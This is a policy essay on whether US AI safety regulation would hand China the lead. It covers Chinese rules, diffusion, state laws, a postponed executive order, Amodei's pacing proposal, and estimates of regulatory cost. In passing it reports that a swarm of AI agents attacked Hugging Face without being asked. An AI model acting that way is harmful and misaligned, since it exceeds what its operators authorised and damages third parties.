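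If distillation matters a great deal, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, since they would have weaker models to learn from. The effect would be delayed, because they could spend the first months of an American pause catching up with models already on the market. With a lag of three or four months, that may be enough to close most of the gap.

### The final rules and their enforcement

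The essay had a second reason to expect Chinese developers to stay behind, namely the burden of China's own rules. Its strictest evidence was the draft of April 2023, and Beijing softened that draft within three months, as Ding had predicted. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023:

| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
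|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development mentioned in the article on scope | Services for the public in mainland China; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make data more accurate |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |

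China's rules still impose political control. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A February 2024 technical standard requires the provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The model must also answer at least 95% of a set of questions it should not refuse, which limits the over-blocking that the essay described.

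Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that China's AI rules are less strict than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she reads them partly as a signal to investors and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The state promotes, buys and invests in AI as well as regulating it, and its agencies have been reluctant to punish AI companies. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but that it is also dangerous because regulators may react only after a serious accident.

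Companies that have gone through registration describe it as a burden. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others on politically sensitive questions. An employee of one Hangzhou company said it failed its first review without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. A delay of months would be long for an American company too. Even so, 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, according to China's internet regulator.

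Zhang and the companies largely describe different things. Beijing is strict about political speech in products for the public but relaxed about most other risks, and the political rules seem to do little harm to a model's general ability. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company can evidently satisfy the censors at home and still sell a capable model abroad. Registration delays a launch but doesn't stop work on the next model, because the final rules exempt research.

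Considering only Chinese regulation, the second premise, that nothing would hold Chinese developers back as much as regulation would hold back American ones, is therefore stronger than the essay allowed. But chips weaken the premise, because the main restrictions on Chinese developers are now Washington's limits on their access to chips, and Congress could regulate American companies without lifting those limits.

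### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding came to think that the contest to build the best model was a poor measure of national power. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he complains that analysts are preoccupied with whether China can produce its own ChatGPT, and he cites the essay in a footnote to that complaint. He also acknowledges that some Chinese models had overtaken their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks.

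Ding's own measure is diffusion, or how widely a country adopts a technology. Some technologies, such as electricity, improve for decades, are used in almost every industry, and need further inventions in each industry before they bring large benefits. Factories had to reorganise before electric power made them much more productive. Ding thinks AI is one of these technologies. The country that gains most from such a technology is the one that adopts it most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. He argues that the United States overtook Britain and Germany between 1870 and 1914 more by spreading machine tools across its industries than by leading in new sectors such as chemicals.

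He found China far behind by this standard. Companies get much of their AI through the cloud, and in 2018 more than 85% of American companies used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that less than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. China had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Censorship was also a factor, because Chinese limits on foreign cloud services and on moving data made it harder for small companies to use the cloud.

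Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and those who think China now spreads AI quickly can cite newer figures. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. That August the State Council set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027. Cheap open-weight models also remove some of the obstacles that Ding lists, including high costs and state-owned companies' reluctance to put their data in someone else's cloud. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests.

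Targets may not be met, and Ding warns against confusing casual use with serious adoption. In a six-country survey from April 2024 that he cites, only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day, so slow adoption was not unique to China. User counts don't show whether factories and hospitals have changed how they work, but the newer figures make it unsafe to assume that China will be slow to adopt AI.

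If Ding is right, a rule that delays the next frontier model by a few months does the United States little harm, while a rule that stops hospitals or banks from using existing models could do much more. His argument applies less well to military power, because a government needs only one capable model and a small team to attack another country's computer networks, even if few companies in its own country use AI.

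### Toner's later position

Toner, CSET's interim executive director by 2025, moved from asking who was ahead to asking what being ahead would achieve. She told 80,000 Hours that American officials had never agreed on the purpose of their chip controls. They first cited Chinese weapons and human-rights abuses, although neither usually needs huge clusters of data-centre chips. They then said the aim was to prevent China from building very advanced AI, which she finds more sensible. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, later defined winning as a larger share of the chip market, so selling chips to China counted as success.

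She sees no clear finish line in the competition and doubts that China's leaders expect superhuman AI soon. If they don't, an American company has less reason to cut safety testing short for fear of a Chinese sprint. The counterargument is that a finish line may exist even if Beijing doesn't believe in it. CFR's suggestion that AI is already speeding up American AI development lends this some support. A small lead could then grow by itself, and a delay of a few months at the wrong time could be hard to make up.

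Toner's point about theft applies even then. If a company moves fast but guards its models badly, its lead is not secure, because a rival can catch up at once by stealing the trained parameters. Stronger security would slow American developers somewhat, but a rule requiring it could still leave the United States further ahead.

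## The China argument against particular American rules, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, American companies and politicians used the China argument in four large disputes over AI rules. The proposals ranged from safety tests in one state to a slowdown of the whole industry, but their warning about China hardly changed.

### State laws, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

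Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that it would require large developers to run tests they had already promised to run. If so, the law would have added paperwork and legal risk but not much delay. The legal risk was the more serious worry, because a developer could not know in advance what a court would accept as reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, and so would miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. This objection concerned the bill's design, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument persuaded him. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

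In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This time people used the China argument to try to cancel rules that already existed. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements that year about the race with China. Its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

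Forty state attorneys general objected that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. Dario Amodei, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, called the ban too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 in July. The complaint about a patchwork has some merit, but a national standard would also end the patchwork, and the China argument gives no reason to go without one. In December 2025 President Trump tried to block state AI laws another way, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

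Transformer's history of these campaigns draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In its comments on the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". This research establishes who paid for the message and how often they repeated it, but provides much less evidence about how many legislators it persuaded. The Senate vote suggests that a well-funded campaign can fail badly.

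### The postponed order of May 2026

The third dispute was over a voluntary rule. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because the model's hacking abilities could have helped criminals attack critical infrastructure. Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the plan.

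On May 21, Trump postponed the signing ceremony planned for that day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", and that the order "could have been a blocker". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend, so China may not have been the only reason.

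David Sacks, who had left as the White House's AI adviser in March, had called Trump that day, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The argument has some force, since a company that skipped the review could look reckless if its model later caused harm. But the administration was already restricting releases without any written rule. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Developers therefore faced government control with or without the order, and under the order they would at least have known how long a review could last.

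Trump's supporters were divided. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him in a letter to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. Trump put off the signing indefinitely.

### Pacing and the White House accord

In September the companies themselves asked to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to.

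Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting training. Musk and Sam Altman said they shared his concerns.

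Trump replied the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but conceded that "we can put guardrails" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if the companies wanted to slow down, "that's fine", but that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Sacks likewise told the companies to "go ahead" without waiting for permission.

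This position is hard to reconcile with the China argument. If American developers slow down for six months, China gains the same six months whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown overnight, while Congress takes months to repeal a law. That is a good reason to write an expiry date into the law. Telling companies to go ahead with a slowdown also doesn't solve the problem Amodei raised, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its American rivals.

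Johnson had a second objection that did not depend on China. He said the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He told NBC that he would call the House back to vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act at once to slow AI development.

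A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the fourth premise in its most extreme form. He said at an event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In October, Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) reported that after the essay he had criticised alarmism and said the companies must own their risks, but had also announced that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

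On September 29 Trump and the heads of AI companies met and signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

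An auditor can work while training continues, so these commitments should do little to reduce the American lead. But a company can abandon them. In his second essay, published in November, Amodei therefore called for legislation, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves.

### What safety rules would cost

All four disputes were partly about premise 1, that rules would slow American developers enough to matter. Scott Alexander estimated the slowdown in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, a similar New York bill called the RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. All three focus on publishing safety policies, testing for catastrophic abilities, reporting dangerous results and protecting whistleblowers.

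Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, extra staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for the requirements he expects next, which are outside audits and chips that report their location.

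He then compares this cost with the American advantage in compute. The United States had about ten times as much as China. If training becomes 2% more expensive, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best can train one 9.8 times the size. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage puts the United States one to two years ahead. If the time advantage grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, the rules would shorten that lead by log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9%, which is three to six days.

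The inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on the cost of training. If a training run costs $1 billion, the same $25 million is 2.5% of it, or 25% with the tenfold allowance for staff and delay. The same formula then gives a loss of five to ten weeks.

Many laws at once could have a similar effect. Ten rules that each add 1% to costs would cause a delay of about two to four and a half weeks, and ten that each add 10% would cause a delay of five to ten months. But state disclosure laws overlap, and a company can send much the same document to California and New York. The costs multiply only if states require different tests or contradict each other, and opponents of a patchwork of state laws would need to show that this is happening.

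Compute is also an imperfect measure of the lead. Chinese models in 2026 were months behind American ones, not the one to two years Alexander gives, and compute figures leave out the burden that rules place on AI's users. Astral Codex Ten cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to carry out yearly assessments and hear appeals. Alexander thinks such duties could discourage small organisations from using AI at all. If Jeffrey Ding's view of diffusion is right, this kind of law matters more to the contest with China than SB 53 does.

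SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and it did not prevent the acceleration that Amodei described that summer. Progress might have been slightly faster without the law, but a large delay is unlikely. Anthropic also wants stricter rules than SB 53, which suggests that it finds the existing ones manageable, though a smaller company might not.

### A 90-day review and a three-month lead

An extra expense reduces the American lead by a percentage, while a delay subtracts days from it, however little the delay costs. The maximum delay under the May 2026 order, for example, is 90 days, almost exactly the American lead in released models, which was 93 days in early December by Sebastian Raschka's measure.

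Suppose that Congress made the review compulsory and that it always took the full 90 days. Suppose also that the American lead in development is the same as the public one, and that Chinese developers keep their own pace:

| Rule | Lead in released models | Lead in development |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 93 days | 93 days |
| Disclosure | About 93 days | About 93 days |
| 90-day review, overlapping with 60 days of testing the company would do anyway | 63 days | 93 days |
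| 90-day review after the company's own testing | 3 days | 93 days |
| Six-month halt to training | 90 days behind | 90 days behind |

A compulsory review could therefore use up nearly all of the lead that customers see. It would not slow development directly, because engineers can train the next model while officials examine the last one. The loss also doesn't grow with each release, because every model is delayed by the same 90 days.

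Even the public loss may be smaller than 90 days, since Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have to wait too. The government would also see each model before the public did, so American agencies could prepare their defences during the review.

The review would postpone the sales that help pay for the next model. If it also covered a company's internal use of its models, it would slow development directly, since companies now use unreleased models to help build new ones. A disclosure rule would not delay sales or slow development.

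### Slowing down alone

The China argument is still strongest against a long slowdown by the United States alone. If the United States is three months ahead and works at half speed, it loses its lead after six months and is three months behind after a year. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which is longer than any recent estimate of the lead. If AI speeds up its own development, the lost lead would be harder to regain. Within days of the essay, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

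Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the American lead over authoritarian governments would limit how far the United States could slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to widen the lead by stopping sales of powerful chips and chip-making machines to China, and by acting against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to widen it significantly over three to five years.

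Chip policy can have larger effects than disclosure laws. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Alexander estimates that the safety rules would lower the ratio from 10 to 9.8. He points out that Sacks opposed such rules as a danger to the American lead while working to loosen the chip controls. Sacks argues that the United States is better off with Chinese AI running on American chips than with a Chinese chip industry that doesn't need them. Export controls work slowly, however, and a slowdown that began tomorrow would use up the lead in much less than three to five years.

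Better security could help sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models. Alexander shares Toner's concern about theft, which is one reason he thinks safety rules might even help the United States against China.

A mutual agreement would remove the problem, but each side would need to verify that the other was complying. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as nascent. Bessent said in November that the two governments had set up a dialogue in which they could compare methods of testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

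China's first official response to pacing was hostile. The foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that these attacks overwhelmingly concerned the way Amodei talked about China and his call for export controls, and only touched on pacing. American executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had made similar appeals in June and July, and Beijing had not responded officially.

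Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of the policy community said privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in pacing as a response. These remarks can't show how widespread the interest is or whether the leadership shares it, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

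Some of the people who build Chinese models also see distrust of American companies as common sense. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that holding up his own company's work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Two of the replies to the China argument therefore conflict. Export controls give the United States more time to slow down safely, but they also give Chinese developers a reason to believe that the slowdown is meant to hold them back.

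Describing AI development as a race can have the same effect. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in summer 2025 said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails there.
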